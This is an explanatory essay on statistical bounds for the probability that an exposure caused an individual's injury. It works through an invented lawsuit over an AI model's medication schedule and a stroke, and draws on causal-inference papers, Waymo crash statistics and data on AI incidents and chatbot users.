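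The true figure could be above 67%, and how far above depends partly on how one understands chance. Suppose that all patients are alike and that strokes are pure chance, with a probability of 3% with the schedule and 1% without it. The model Watson and Beckers use treats what would have happened without the schedule as a fresh draw, unaffected by the stroke that did happen. The patient would then have escaped a stroke 99% of the time, so the probability of necessity is 99%. But the same calculation also gives 99% for a schedule that has no effect on the risk, leaving it at 1%. A court would be wise to stay with the lower limit, which would be zero for such a schedule.

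### If the schedule never prevents a stroke

Under monotonicity, the schedule never prevents a stroke, so the 100 patients who would have had a stroke without it must all be among the 300 who had one with it. The schedule therefore caused the other 200 strokes, and the probability that it caused a given patient's stroke is exactly the lower limit of 67%.

Epidemiologists often call this figure the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl think the name is a mistake, because the calculation uses only two rates. The figure measures attribution only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the injury. They observe that people who use it rarely mention either condition.

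Without an assumption about confounding, monotonicity helps very little here. It settles two rows of the table, since the 9,700 must all be immune and the 900 all doomed. But the probabilities of harm and necessity depend on the other two rows, the 300 and the 89,100, which are as mixed as before. The probability of harm can still be anywhere from 0 to 89.4%, and the probability of necessity anywhere from 0 to 1. Monotonicity does narrow the estimate of how many strokes there would have been if nobody had received the schedule, from between 900 and 10,900 to between 900 and 1,200.

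The assumption is also hard to believe, because it is false if the assistant's answers prevented harm to even a few people. Even a schedule that was too fast may have partly protected patients who would otherwise have stopped overnight, and others may have read a line about stroke risk in the answer and decided not to stop at all.

Monotonicity is an even stranger assumption if chance plays any part in strokes. In Watson and Beckers's model, the probability that the schedule saves a particular patient is that patient's risk of a stroke without it multiplied by their chance of avoiding one with it. Monotonicity requires this product to be zero for every patient, so each patient must either have no risk without the schedule or be certain to have a stroke with it. Watson and Beckers therefore call such assumptions ill-suited to models that involve real chance.

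The claimant does not need to assume monotonicity, though. If the schedule prevented 30 strokes among the 10,000, it must have caused 230 to leave the same total, and the probability of necessity rises to 77%. The company is more likely to need the assumption. If the risk ratio were 1.5, the company would want to show that the probability was exactly a third rather than at least a third, and to do that it would have to argue that its assistant had never protected anybody.

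### A reason that nobody recorded

The weak point in the claimant's argument is the assumption that the groups were alike. Suppose that some patients had already decided to stop, and that nobody recorded this. These patients make up four sevenths of those who received the schedule and one seventh of those who didn't. Without the schedule, their risk of stroke is 4%, since most would have stopped anyway, and the risk for everyone else is 0.5%. The next table gives the strokes that would have occurred if nobody had received the schedule.

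| | Patients who received it | Their strokes without it | Patients who did not | Their strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had resolved to stop (4%) | 5,714 | 229 | 12,857 | 514 |
| Everyone else (0.5%) | 4,286 | 21 | 77,143 | 386 |
| Total | 10,000 | 250 | 90,000 | 900 |

The right-hand side reproduces the recorded 900 strokes in 90,000 patients, a rate of 1%. The recorded counts are the same whether or not the trait exists, so no statistical test on them could detect it. But if the trait exists, the 10,000 would have had 250 strokes without the schedule, not 100. Up to 250 of their 300 strokes could have happened anyway. The schedule must then have caused at least 50, which lowers the lower limit from 67% to 17%.

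The same reasoning works for any baseline risk of the exposed, q, which is the risk they would have faced without the exposure. At most a share q of the exposed can have been both injured and doomed, so the rest of the injured must have been hurt. Dividing by the injury rate among the exposed gives:

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − q / P(Y=1 | X=1), or zero if that is negative

The risk-ratio formula is the special case in which q, the exposed person's own risk without the exposure, equals the rate among unexposed people. Dawid and colleagues write their bound in the general form, which uses q itself. That form is better because it makes clear that no record contains q.

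| Baseline risk of the exposed (q) | Strokes expected among the 10,000 | Lower limit on the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 93% |
| 1% | 100 | 67% |
| 1.5% | 150 | 50% |
| 2.5% | 250 | 17% |
| 3% or more | 300 or more | 0% |

The claimant needs q to be below 1.5%. With the risks in this example, q reaches 1.5% if two sevenths of the patients who received the schedule had already decided to stop, which is twice the share among the other patients. People who ask how to stop a medicine are probably at least twice as likely as others to have already decided to stop it.

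Tian and Pearl point out that a small confounding error can distort the probability of necessity this much. In the example with the hidden trait, the stroke rate among all 100,000 patients would have been 1.15% if nobody had received the schedule, against the 1% one would infer from the unexposed. That gap of 0.15 percentage points would matter little in planning a health service. But correcting the probability of necessity requires dividing the gap by the 0.3% of patients who both received the schedule and had a stroke, which gives a correction of 50 percentage points.

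A high risk ratio leaves more room for error. Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug that many people in France took to suppress appetite until the authorities withdrew it. One study compared 27 patients who had unexplained heart-valve disease with 54 who did not. Nineteen of the 27 had taken the drug, compared with three of the 54. That gives an odds ratio of 40, which is close to the risk ratio when a disease is rare. Adjusting for body mass index, diabetes and use of a related drug reduced the odds ratio to 17. The lower limit fell only from about 97% to 94%, and hidden differences would have to make the users' baseline risk more than eight times that of non-users to bring it under 50%. Another study, which used the records of over a million diabetic patients, found a risk ratio of 3.1 for hospital admission with valve disease. That gives a limit of 68%, which would drop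 below 50% if the users' baseline risk were only 1.6 times as high. Dawid and colleagues warn against taking either study's ratio as a sound measure of cause, but the contrast shows why a claimant who relies on a ratio of 3, as in the stroke case, is in a difficult position.

The usual ways to make progress are sensitivity analysis, which works out how strong a hidden trait would have to be to change the conclusion, and experiments, which can measure the missing risk. The trait matters here only because it changes patients' risk without the schedule. The claimant does not also have to show that the people who asked were no more sensitive to the schedule than the people who didn't, because that sensitivity is not in the formula.

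### Fewer injuries overall, and still one caused

A company might answer the claimant with a different kind of figure, showing that its system reduces injuries overall. The four types make it easy to see what such a figure is worth. With the exposure, the people injured are the doomed and the hurt. Without it, they are the doomed and the helped. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the doomed, as Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, shows for a medical treatment:

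P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) = probability of harm − probability of benefit

The probability of benefit is the share of people who would be injured only without the exposure. The average effect, or risk difference, is the probability of harm minus the probability of benefit. It equals the probability of harm only if the exposure never helps anyone. In the version of the stroke case with the hidden trait, the schedule added a net 50 strokes among the 10,000 people. It may have caused 50 and prevented none, or caused 300 and prevented 250.

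The stroke records alone do not show whether the average effect was harmful or beneficial. At most 89.4% of patients were hurt, and by the same counting at most 10.6% (the 9,700 plus the 900) were helped, so the average effect lies between a rise of 89.4 percentage points and a fall of 10.6. Without further assumptions, the range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

Driverless cars are a case in which the average probably favours the machine. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, or about 182 crashes instead of about 1,023.

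Even if the comparison is exactly right, it gives only the difference between crashes prevented and crashes caused. Human drivers might have had all 182 crashes too, in which case the cars prevented 841 and caused none. Or human drivers might have avoided all 182 and had 1,023 different ones, in which case the cars prevented 1,023 and caused 182. The breakdown suggests that the answer may vary with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, but those in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another fell only from 169 to 88. Some of those 88 may have happened because the software braked where a person would not have. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the totals can't be used to distinguish these from crashes in which a distracted driver would have hit any car in front.

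The comparison is inexact, and Waymo says that no perfect one exists. The company leaves freeways out of its benchmark, weights it towards the streets where its cars drive, and raises it to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. But Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough that people would normally report them. There is therefore little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

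For someone injured in one of the 182 crashes, a risk ratio of about 0.18 means the probability of necessity could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The safety record doesn't help that person prove causation or give the defendant a defence on it, so a jury would have to look at the crash itself.

With a yes-or-no injury the identity at least keeps comparisons consistent, because an output causes more injuries than it prevents exactly when it raises the total. Injuries that come in degrees are less orderly. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, the dormant form of the disease:

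- With no treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest stay as they are.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with an infection that resists strong drugs.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the others with an infection that resists weak drugs.

The six outcomes are ranked from death, the worst, through the two resistant infections and the latent infection to the two kinds of cure. However the outcomes pair up within individual patients, at least half do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would do better on the new option as would do worse would keep cycling from nothing to strong antibiotics, to weak ones, and back to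 nothing. Comparing average scores can't produce such a cycle. If the outcomes score from 1 to 6, for example, all three options average 3.5, so the doctor has no reason to switch.

The stroke claimant compares one schedule with one alternative, so the circle can't arise in that lawsuit. The company could face it, though, if it graded strokes by severity and chose among a fast schedule, a slow one and a refusal by counting how many patients each would leave worse off.

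## What would make the bounds narrow enough to use?

The stroke claimant needs q, the baseline risk of the exposed, to be below 1.5%, but nobody has measured q. Several methods limit it indirectly, using expert judgment, a stand-in for the hidden trait, a trial, or more facts about the patients. Some of them greatly narrow the range for the probability of harm without helping the claimant, because a lawsuit depends on the lower limit on the probability of necessity.

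The methods are easier to compare on an example with a known answer. In the hidden-trait version of the stroke case, patients who had already decided to stop had a 4% risk of stroke without the schedule, and everyone else had a 0.5% risk. Suppose the schedule leaves the first risk at 4%, since those patients would stop anyway, and raises the second to 1.67%. The 10,000 patients then have 229 + 71 = 300 strokes, which matches the records. Someone who knew all these risks could put the probability of harm between 0.95% and 2.1%, and the probability of necessity between 17% and 100%. With the records alone, the ranges are 0–89.4% and 0–100%.

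### How risky is the riskiest hidden group?

Peña supposes that patients can be sorted into hidden groups within which receiving the exposure is unrelated to a patient's prospects, and asks experts for four numbers: the lowest and highest injury risks in any group without the exposure, and the lowest and highest with it.

| | Lowest in any hidden group | Highest in any hidden group |
|---|---|---|
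| Risk without the exposure | m (0.5% in the stroke example) | M (4%) |
| Risk with the exposure | m1 (1.67%) | M1 (4%) |

Write r1 for the recorded injury rate among the exposed and r0 for the rate among the unexposed, here 3% and 1%. Peña's bounds then simplify to:

probability of harm ≥ P(X=1) × max(0, r1 − M) + P(X=0) × max(0, m1 − r0)

probability of harm ≤ P(X=1) × min(r1, 1 − m) + P(X=0) × min(M1, 1 − r0)

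Each line adds up the people the exposure hurt in the exposed group and the people it would have hurt in the unexposed group. In the lower limit, a share r1 of the exposed were injured and at most a share M would have been injured anyway, so the exposure hurt at least r1 − M of them. Among the unexposed, a share r0 were injured and at least a share m1 would have been injured with the exposure, so it would have hurt at least m1 − r0 of them.

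With the stroke figures, the bounds narrow from 0–89.4% to 0.6–3.9%. Most of that narrowing comes from assuming that no large group of patients has anything near a 90% risk of stroke within 90 days, a judgment any cardiologist could make.

Peña's own example is less dramatic. It concerns an invented disease, a treatment, and a law against recording whether patients belong to a minority group. Peña codes Y=1 as survival. With Y=1 as death instead, to match the stroke table, the death rates are:

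| | Share of population | Share treated | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Minority | 10% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Without the group records, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.22. Peña finds that an epidemiologist with a rough idea of the four parameters could narrow this to between 0 and 0.18, and that exact values would lower the upper limit to 0.156. The full model gives 0 to 0.12. Rough values therefore provide 40% of the narrowing that the full model does, and exact values provide 64%.

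The bounds on the probability of benefit narrow more, from 0–0.79 to 0.15–0.65. Peña then adds a consistency check, which is that benefit minus harm must equal the net share of the population that treatment saves. The same parameters put that share at 15% to 55%, so harm can be as high as 0.18 only if benefit is at least 0.33. If a death caused counts 1.5 times as much as a death prevented, the treatment's worst-case score rises from −0.12 to 0.06, so the benefit outweighs the harm even in the worst case. Peña prints the second score as −0.06, but 0.33 − 1.5 × 0.18 is positive.

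None of this settles what the stroke claimant must prove. Peña gives general bounds for the probability of necessity and leaves the adaptation to readers, but it is short. The baseline risk q is an average over the hidden groups to which the exposed belong, so it can't exceed M, the risk in the worst of them. Putting M in place of q gives:

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − M / P(Y=1 | X=1), or zero if that is negative

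This bound exceeds one half only if M is less than half the injury rate among the exposed, which here means less than 1.5%. But M is 4%, so the bound is zero. The positive lower limit of 0.6% on the probability of harm doesn't help the claimant, because it comes entirely from the 90,000 people who never received the schedule.

The requirement is hard to meet for any exposure with a modest risk ratio. M is at least 1%, the average risk among the unexposed, so the claimant has to show that no relevant group has more than one and a half times that average. Stroke risk varies between patients by far more than that. The rule also treats all 10,000 as if they belonged to the riskiest group, when in the example only four sevenths do. A claimant who can prove something about that share should use q itself.

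Experts also have to decide how finely to divide the patients. Finer groups have more extreme risks, and at the limit each patient is a separate group with a risk of 0 or 100%, which makes M useless. The sensible choice is the coarsest grouping that still explains who received the schedule. Peña prefers these parameters to q because they describe how injuries come about, and people tend to store causal knowledge in that form. That is probably true of experts, but using these parameters gives the claimant a much weaker bound.

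### A stand-in for the hidden trait

If the records contain a proxy, a variable related to the hidden trait, Peña's second method can use it and needs no estimates from experts. The hidden trait must have only two values. The proxy must also be nondifferential, meaning that once the trait is known, the proxy carries no further information about who received the exposure or who was injured.

Adjusting for an imperfect proxy of a confounding trait removes part of the confounding. If the trait raises the risk of injury in both exposed and unexposed people, or lowers it in both, the adjusted effect lies between the crude effect and the true one. Analysts can't check this condition directly, but it holds exactly when the same condition holds for the proxy, which they can check. The true effect then lies beyond the adjusted estimate, in the direction that the adjustment moved it.

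In Peña's example, the proxy is whether someone sought help for an unrelated illness in the past year, which 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority did. Using this proxy lowers the upper limit on the probability of benefit from 0.79 to 0.55, and checking the direction of the trait's effect on treatment lowers it further, to 0.45. The full model gives 0.30 to 0.42, so the final upper limit is close to the truth, but the lower limit stays at zero.

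Peña also used 100,000 randomly generated probability distributions to test a version of the bounds that works whatever the directions are. In 70% of cases, this version gave a narrower range than the records alone, by an average of 0.17. But random distributions rarely resemble a population in which 1% of people have a stroke, so the 70% is weak evidence of how often a proxy would help in a case like this one.

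For the stroke records, suppose that 60% of the patients who had decided to stop had once asked a pharmacist about side effects, and 20% of the others had. Comparing patients with the same answer on this proxy raises the number of strokes expected among the 10,000 without the schedule from 100 to 115. The true number is 250. Deciding to stop makes patients more likely both to ask for a schedule and to have a stroke, so by the result Peña uses, 115 is a minimum. The company can therefore say that the claimant's lower limit is at most 62%, not 67%, but the proxy does not help the claimant. It could show that the lower limit is at least a certain figure only if the people who asked for a schedule were at lower risk than the rest.

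A missed prescription refill does not meet the condition for a proxy, because missing tablets directly raises the risk of a stroke. Two separate proxies for the same trait would be far more useful than one. Peña reports that Kuroki and Pearl showed that two proxies, or one proxy with known error rates, are enough to calculate exactly what the injury rate would be without the exposure.

### A trial and the records together

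A randomised trial can measure that rate directly. Suppose, leaving ethics aside, that researchers randomly assign the schedule among patients on the medicine and find stroke rates of 2.1% with the schedule and 1.15% without it. On its own, the trial gives a lower limit of 1 − 1.15/2.1, or 45%. But that figure describes strokes among people who were assigned the schedule at random, whereas the claimant asked for it.

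The records make up the difference. If nobody received the schedule, the trial implies 1,150 strokes among the 100,000. The 90,000 who didn't receive it had 900 of these, so the other 250 must belong to the 10,000 who did. They actually had 300, so the schedule caused at least 50, or 17%. Tian and Pearl give the general formula:

probability of necessity ≥ [P(Y=1) − P(Y0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1), or zero if that is negative

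Here P(Y=1) is the stroke rate in the whole population as things were, 1.2%, and P(Y0=1) is the rate in the trial's control arm.

| Evidence | Calculation | Lower limit on the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Records alone, assuming the groups were alike | 1 − 1/3 | 67% |
| Trial alone, assuming the claimant resembles its participants | 1 − 1.15/2.1 | 45% |
| Both together, with neither assumption | (1.2 − 1.15)/0.3 | 17% |

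The combined figure is the lowest because many patients who asked for a schedule had already decided to stop, and the schedule does not affect their stroke rate. These patients make up 57% of those who asked but only 19% of a trial drawn from all patients.

Combining data can also raise the figure, as in Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over Mr. A, where the trial alone suggested only 12.5%. In that trial, 1.4% of patients died without the drug. Among people who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died. The overall death rate was therefore 1.5%, and users who died were 0.1% of everyone. The formula gives (1.5 − 1.4)/0.1, which is 100%. The second set of figures is informative because it is biased. Compared with the trial, it shows that terminal patients avoided the drug, so the users who died were not already dying. The manufacturer in the story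 wants the court to reject these figures because of the bias, arguing that the sickest patients may have wanted the drug most.

Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers to show how useful the bounds can be. Non-users who died are 1.4% of the whole population, so the death rate if nobody took the drug can't be lower than 1.4%. The death rate in the trial's control arm was exactly 1.4%, which makes the lower limit on the probability of harm 100%. At 1.45% the lower limit would be 50%, and at 1.5% it would be zero. Tian and Pearl set sampling error aside, but if the control arm had 1,000 patients, its standard error would be about 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.1-point difference between a lower limit of 100% and one of zero.

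*Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) gives a second example that reaches 100% and contains the same coincidence. In the trial, 12% of people die without the drug. In the observational data, 24 of 100 non-users and 18 of 100 users die, so non-users who died are again exactly 12% of all 200 people. Real data could come close to this only if almost nobody who took the drug would have died without it.

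The formula subtracts trial results from records, or the reverse, so it is valid only if both describe the same population. Tian and Pearl's inequalities provide a partial check. For the stroke patients, the control rate must lie between 0.9% and 10.9%. A rate outside that range by more than chance would explain would show that the trial had recruited different kinds of patients. Within that range, a rate above 1.2% would prove that the schedule prevented some strokes.

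The value of adding observational data to a trial depends on which probability one wants to bound. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, calculate how much observational data can be expected to narrow a trial's bounds on the probability of harm or benefit. The gain is largest when both risks are near one half. In their invented vaccine trial, 53% of vaccinated and 48% of unvaccinated people escape infection, so between 5% and 52% of people benefit. Adding observational data narrows this to 33–41%. For rare outcomes the gain is tiny. The stroke trial alone puts the probability of harm between 0.95% and 2.1%, and adding the records changes neither limit. Without further assumptions, the trial and the records can limit the probability of necessity only when they are combined.

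### How many patients would it take?

The combined method's weak point is precision. Control rates between 0.9% and 1.2% can produce any result from 100% down to zero.

| Stroke rate in the control arm | Strokes left over for the 10,000 | Lower limit on the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0 | 100% |
| 1.00% | 100 | 67% |
| 1.05% | 150 | 50% |
| 1.15% | 250 | 17% |
| 1.20% | 300 | 0% |

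A claimant whose true figure is 67% has to distinguish 1.00% from 1.05%. For that, the standard error should be about half the gap, or 0.025 percentage points. The standard error of a rate p measured on n people is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so:

n = 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.00025² ≈ 160,000

That is 160,000 patients in the control arm alone. Even with that many, the lower limit on the probability of necessity has a standard error of 8 percentage points, because the formula divides the error by 0.3%. With 1,000 controls, the standard error would be over 100 points. Li and Pearl's vaccine trial has 1,500 people in each arm, a size they had recommended for estimating the probability of benefit. The comparison gives some idea of how much harder the legal question is to answer for a rare injury.

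The number of controls the trial needs grows quickly when fewer people receive the output. If 1,000 of the 100,000 patients had received the schedule instead of 10,000, and their stroke rate were still 3%, the divisor would be ten times smaller and the trial would need a hundred times as many controls, about 16 million. The records must also be precise. If the 100,000 patients are a sample from a larger population, their overall stroke rate of 1.2% has a standard error of 0.034 percentage points, which is larger than the trial's standard error.

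A much smaller trial could estimate q just as precisely. Most of the 160,000 would never have asked for a schedule, so they add noise but no information about those who would. Researchers could instead randomise patients at the moment they ask, and give some of them a careful answer in place of the schedule. The stroke rate among patients given the careful answer is q. The standard error can then be 0.25 points instead of 0.025, which requires only about 1,600 patients.

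This design is also easier to justify ethically, because the lower limit needs no new data on people who get the suspect schedule. The records already show 300 strokes among 10,000 people who got it. The company could withdraw the schedule and follow the next few thousand people who ask. The comparison would then no longer be randomised and would depend on later askers resembling earlier ones, but that is a much weaker assumption than that people who ask resemble people who don't. The researchers would also have to choose the careful answer in advance and measure the schedule's effect against it, which is the comparison a negligence court wants.

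### Splitting patients into kinds

Analysts can also narrow the bounds with covariates, which here means characteristics that the exposure does not affect, such as age or sex. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) shows how much a single covariate can help. In its invented study of 700 patients, 68% of those who took a drug recovered, against 54% of those who didn't. Within each sex, however, those who took the drug recovered less often (1% against 11% for women, and 88% against 98% for men). The overall recovery rate was higher with the drug because men recovered more often than women and were more likely to take it. If sex accounts for all the confounding, at most about 1% of patients recover only because of the drug. If analysts use sex only to correct the overall rates and then apply the ordinary bounds, the upper limit is 29.7%.

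The method computes the bounds separately for each kind of patient and then averages them. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, applied it to real data on 192 women with breast cancer in northern Alberta. They bounded the probability that a woman who died, and whose tumour had a high receptor level, would have survived with a low level. Without further information the range was 0 to 1. Splitting the women by cancer stage, and assuming that stage removed all confounding, lowered the upper limit to 0.778. It fell because of stage 3, where 12 of the 14 women with low receptor levels died, so at most about two of the nine deaths among women with high levels at that stage could have been avoided. The lower limit stayed at zero because women with high receptor levels died less often at every stage.

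Covariates raise the lower limit only when the exposure harms some kinds of people on average and protects others, because the protection then offsets part of the harm in the overall rate. Dawid and colleagues construct an extreme case in which 30% of people die with a drug and 12% die without it. Those rates alone give a lower limit of 60% on the probability of necessity. In this case, half the population carry a trait that gives them a 60% death rate with the drug and zero without it. The other half never die with the drug and have a 24% death rate without it. Anyone who took the drug and died must therefore carry the trait and would have lived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 100% even if nobody tested that person for the trait.

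In the stroke example, the schedule raises the risk for one kind of patient and leaves it unchanged for the other. No protection in one group hides harm in the other, so the lower limit stays at 17%. The limit would rise if a gradual schedule protected people who would otherwise have stopped overnight. For example, if the schedule moved both kinds of patient to a risk of 3%, the 10,000 would still have 300 strokes, but the schedule would have caused at least 107 of them among patients who had not decided to stop. That would raise the lower limit to 36%.

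Knowing which kind of patient the claimant was matters far more. The lower limit is 1 − 0.5/1.67, or 70%, for a patient who had not decided to stop, and zero for one who had. The 17% is a weighted average of the two. A sentence in the chat log showing whether the claimant had already decided to stop could therefore help the claimant or the company more than any further figures about patients in general, provided that someone has measured the stroke rates of both kinds.

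Mueller and colleagues have a similar example with a vaccine and two ancestries. The chance that the vaccine would save someone is between 27.5% and 50% if their ancestry is unknown, between 55% and 75% if they are known to have one ancestry, and at most 25% if they are known to have the other. Neither of the last two ranges overlaps the first. Mueller and colleagues explain why this isn't a contradiction by comparing it to a bet on a coin, where the chance of being better off betting on heads than on tails is 50% before the toss and either 0 or 100% after it. Bounds for people in general apply only when the person's own characteristics can't be determined.

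Adding covariates can make an estimate less precise, because each split leaves fewer people in each group. Kuroki and Cai compare ways of estimating the probability of necessity, assuming that the exposure never prevents the injury, so that the probability has a single value. In one of their simulations with 500 people, adding a covariate that had no effect of its own on the injury nearly doubled the variance of the estimate, from 0.0087 to 0.0168.

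### What happens between the text and the stroke

A mediator is a step on the way from exposure to injury. For the schedule, the obvious mediator is whether the patient stops taking the medicine. Dawid and colleagues study cases in which the exposure acts only through the mediator, and call such cases special and unusual. They are quite natural for written advice, though, since a text about tablets can hardly cause a stroke except through what the patient does with the tablets.

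Data on the mediator can't raise the claimant's lower limit if nobody knows the claimant's own mediator value. Dawid and colleagues prove this for cases where the mediator has two values and there is no confounding at any step. In their drug example, the range for the probability of necessity narrows from 60–100% to 60–76%. The upper limit falls because the drug can't have made a difference to anyone whose mediator would have been the same without the drug.

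With rare injuries, the upper limit barely moves. Suppose the groups are alike, and half of those who receive the schedule stop the medicine, compared with 10% of those who don't receive it. Suppose also that the stroke risk is 5.5% for patients who stop and 0.5% for patients who continue. These figures reproduce the recorded rates of 3% and 1%, but the upper limit falls only from 100% to 93%. About one in twelve strokes among the recipients happened to someone who was still taking the medicine. The schedule can't have caused those strokes, except possibly a few bleeding strokes in people who would have stopped without it. In court, the claimant's own tablet box would be much better evidence than this calculation.

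*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li 2027, released in August 2026) extends these methods to exposures and outcomes with more than two values. An assistant, for example, could give a fast schedule, a slow one or a refusal, and strokes vary in severity. The paper's example bounds the share of people who would stay healthy if they took a diabetes drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally and develop diabetes if they never took it. In one invented dataset, using family history lowers the upper bound from 0.551 to 0.033. In another, using blood glucose, a mediator that carries the drug's whole effect, lowers it from 0.507 to 0.151.

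These gains varied widely in simulations by Shu and colleagues. With three levels of exposure and outcome, a covariate narrowed the bounds in 89% of random cases, and a mediator that carried the whole effect did so in 84%. With five levels, the covariate narrowed them in nearly 100% of cases and the mediator in 1%. When the exposure could also affect the outcome in other ways, a mediator narrowed the bounds in 0.04% of cases with three levels and in none of 20 million with four. No kind of mediator changed the lower bound.

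The other approach is to use incomplete causal knowledge. A causal diagram has arrows showing which variables affect which, and earlier methods usually required the whole diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* turns whatever is known into constraints for an optimisation program, which searches for the lowest and highest possible values. For instance, one hospital might have data on age and another on smoking, with no dataset covering both. The program can use the two datasets together as long as the exposure affects neither age nor smoking.

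The improvement over simpler methods is small. In simulations with trial data, observational data and six covariates, the range for the probability of harm was on average 0.397 wide using no covariates, 0.325 using the best single one and 0.317 using all six. In simulations with one covariate and one mediator, the average width was 0.283 using neither, 0.242 using the covariate and 0.231 using both. The averages are over 1,000 random distributions. The simulations did not measure the probability of necessity, although the same program can bound it.

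Assumptions about mediators can also be fragile, as *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows with software that simulates patients. In one model, a treatment leads to one of three equally likely health states, each with a 50% risk of a bad outcome. If two treatments have identical results, then judging by final outcomes alone, up to half of all patients could have a bad outcome under the second treatment that they would have avoided under the first. That limit falls to a third if the treatment affects the outcome only through the health state, and the factors that determine the state are unrelated to those that then determine the outcome.

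Both conditions could easily fail. The treatment might have some other effect, or frail patients might be more likely both to reach a bad state and to do badly once there. Qi and Xiong give each kind of failure a size between 0 and 1. In this model the upper limit rises by half the sum of the two sizes, so it is 38% when each is 0.05. Once they add up to a third, knowing the health state no longer helps. Researchers generally can't determine either size from records. On two public patient simulators in their original settings, the full method did no better than a simpler one that compares health states two at a time.

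Sampling error can cancel the benefit as well. Qi and Xiong compared their method with one that ignored the health states, using equal numbers of observations in six test settings. With 500 observations, the method that ignored the health states gave narrower ranges on average in all six, because theirs had more quantities to estimate. With 50,000, their method gave narrower ranges in five.

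## What population data on AI harm exist?

Real data on AI harm rarely fill all four cells of the table, as the invented stroke records do. News databases, companies, hospitals and survey researchers each have some of the numbers, usually for an exposure much vaguer than one output and often for an outcome nobody could sue over. Much of the recent work is about chatbots and mental health.

### Incident databases

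Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three of them, merged the duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two thirds came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Such databases cover only people who were both exposed to an AI system and injured, and only an unknown fraction of those people. They don't count people who used the same system unharmed, or injuries among people who didn't use it.

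Even that one cell counts incidents rather than people. Allmendinger and colleagues treat each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, however many people it affects. Two of their examples involve Google's parent company in November 2024. The Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Each counts as one incident, and neither is a personal injury like a stroke.

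Causation is also assumed in every entry, because somebody has already decided that an AI system contributed to the harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, and the record must reach someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. If each filter let through half of what reached it, one harm in 64 would appear in the database.

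Sudden, dramatic injuries to vocal English-speaking victims pass the filters most easily. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

Companies' own disclosures add little data. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to filings that companies made to the US securities regulator before and after the event. The companies reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, their filings never mentioned that type of risk. When companies do mention it, they usually warn investors that such harm could happen and don't say how many people were injured. Privately held companies don't make these filings. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was involved in more of the incidents than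 any registered company except Alphabet.

A rising count of incidents is also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI produces more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing the counts by estimates of how many people are exposed. It also proposes correcting for late reports and using Google search trends to adjust for changes in public attention. If reporting were complete, this would give the injury rate among exposed people. But without q, their baseline risk, the probability of necessity could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

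### What companies publish about their users

A company that runs a chatbot can count its users, which a news database cannot do. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, and the share with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the attachment figure. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of German patients seeking psychotherapy, describes OpenAI's data as showing more than a million users in severe distress.

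These percentages describe ChatGPT's users and don't measure its effect on them. Out of every 10,000 people who use it in a week, 15 show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI would publish the same 0.15% if all 15 would have been planning suicide anyway, if ChatGPT drove all 15 to it, or if 30 people would have been planning suicide and ChatGPT dissuaded half of them.

The signs can also appear in a user's first message, before ChatGPT has answered. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of the hidden trait in the stroke example than to a count of injuries. It shows that some users are already at high risk, but nobody can tell whether the trait is more common among users without the same measurement in people who don't use ChatGPT.

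Detection errors also matter when the signs are this rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15%.

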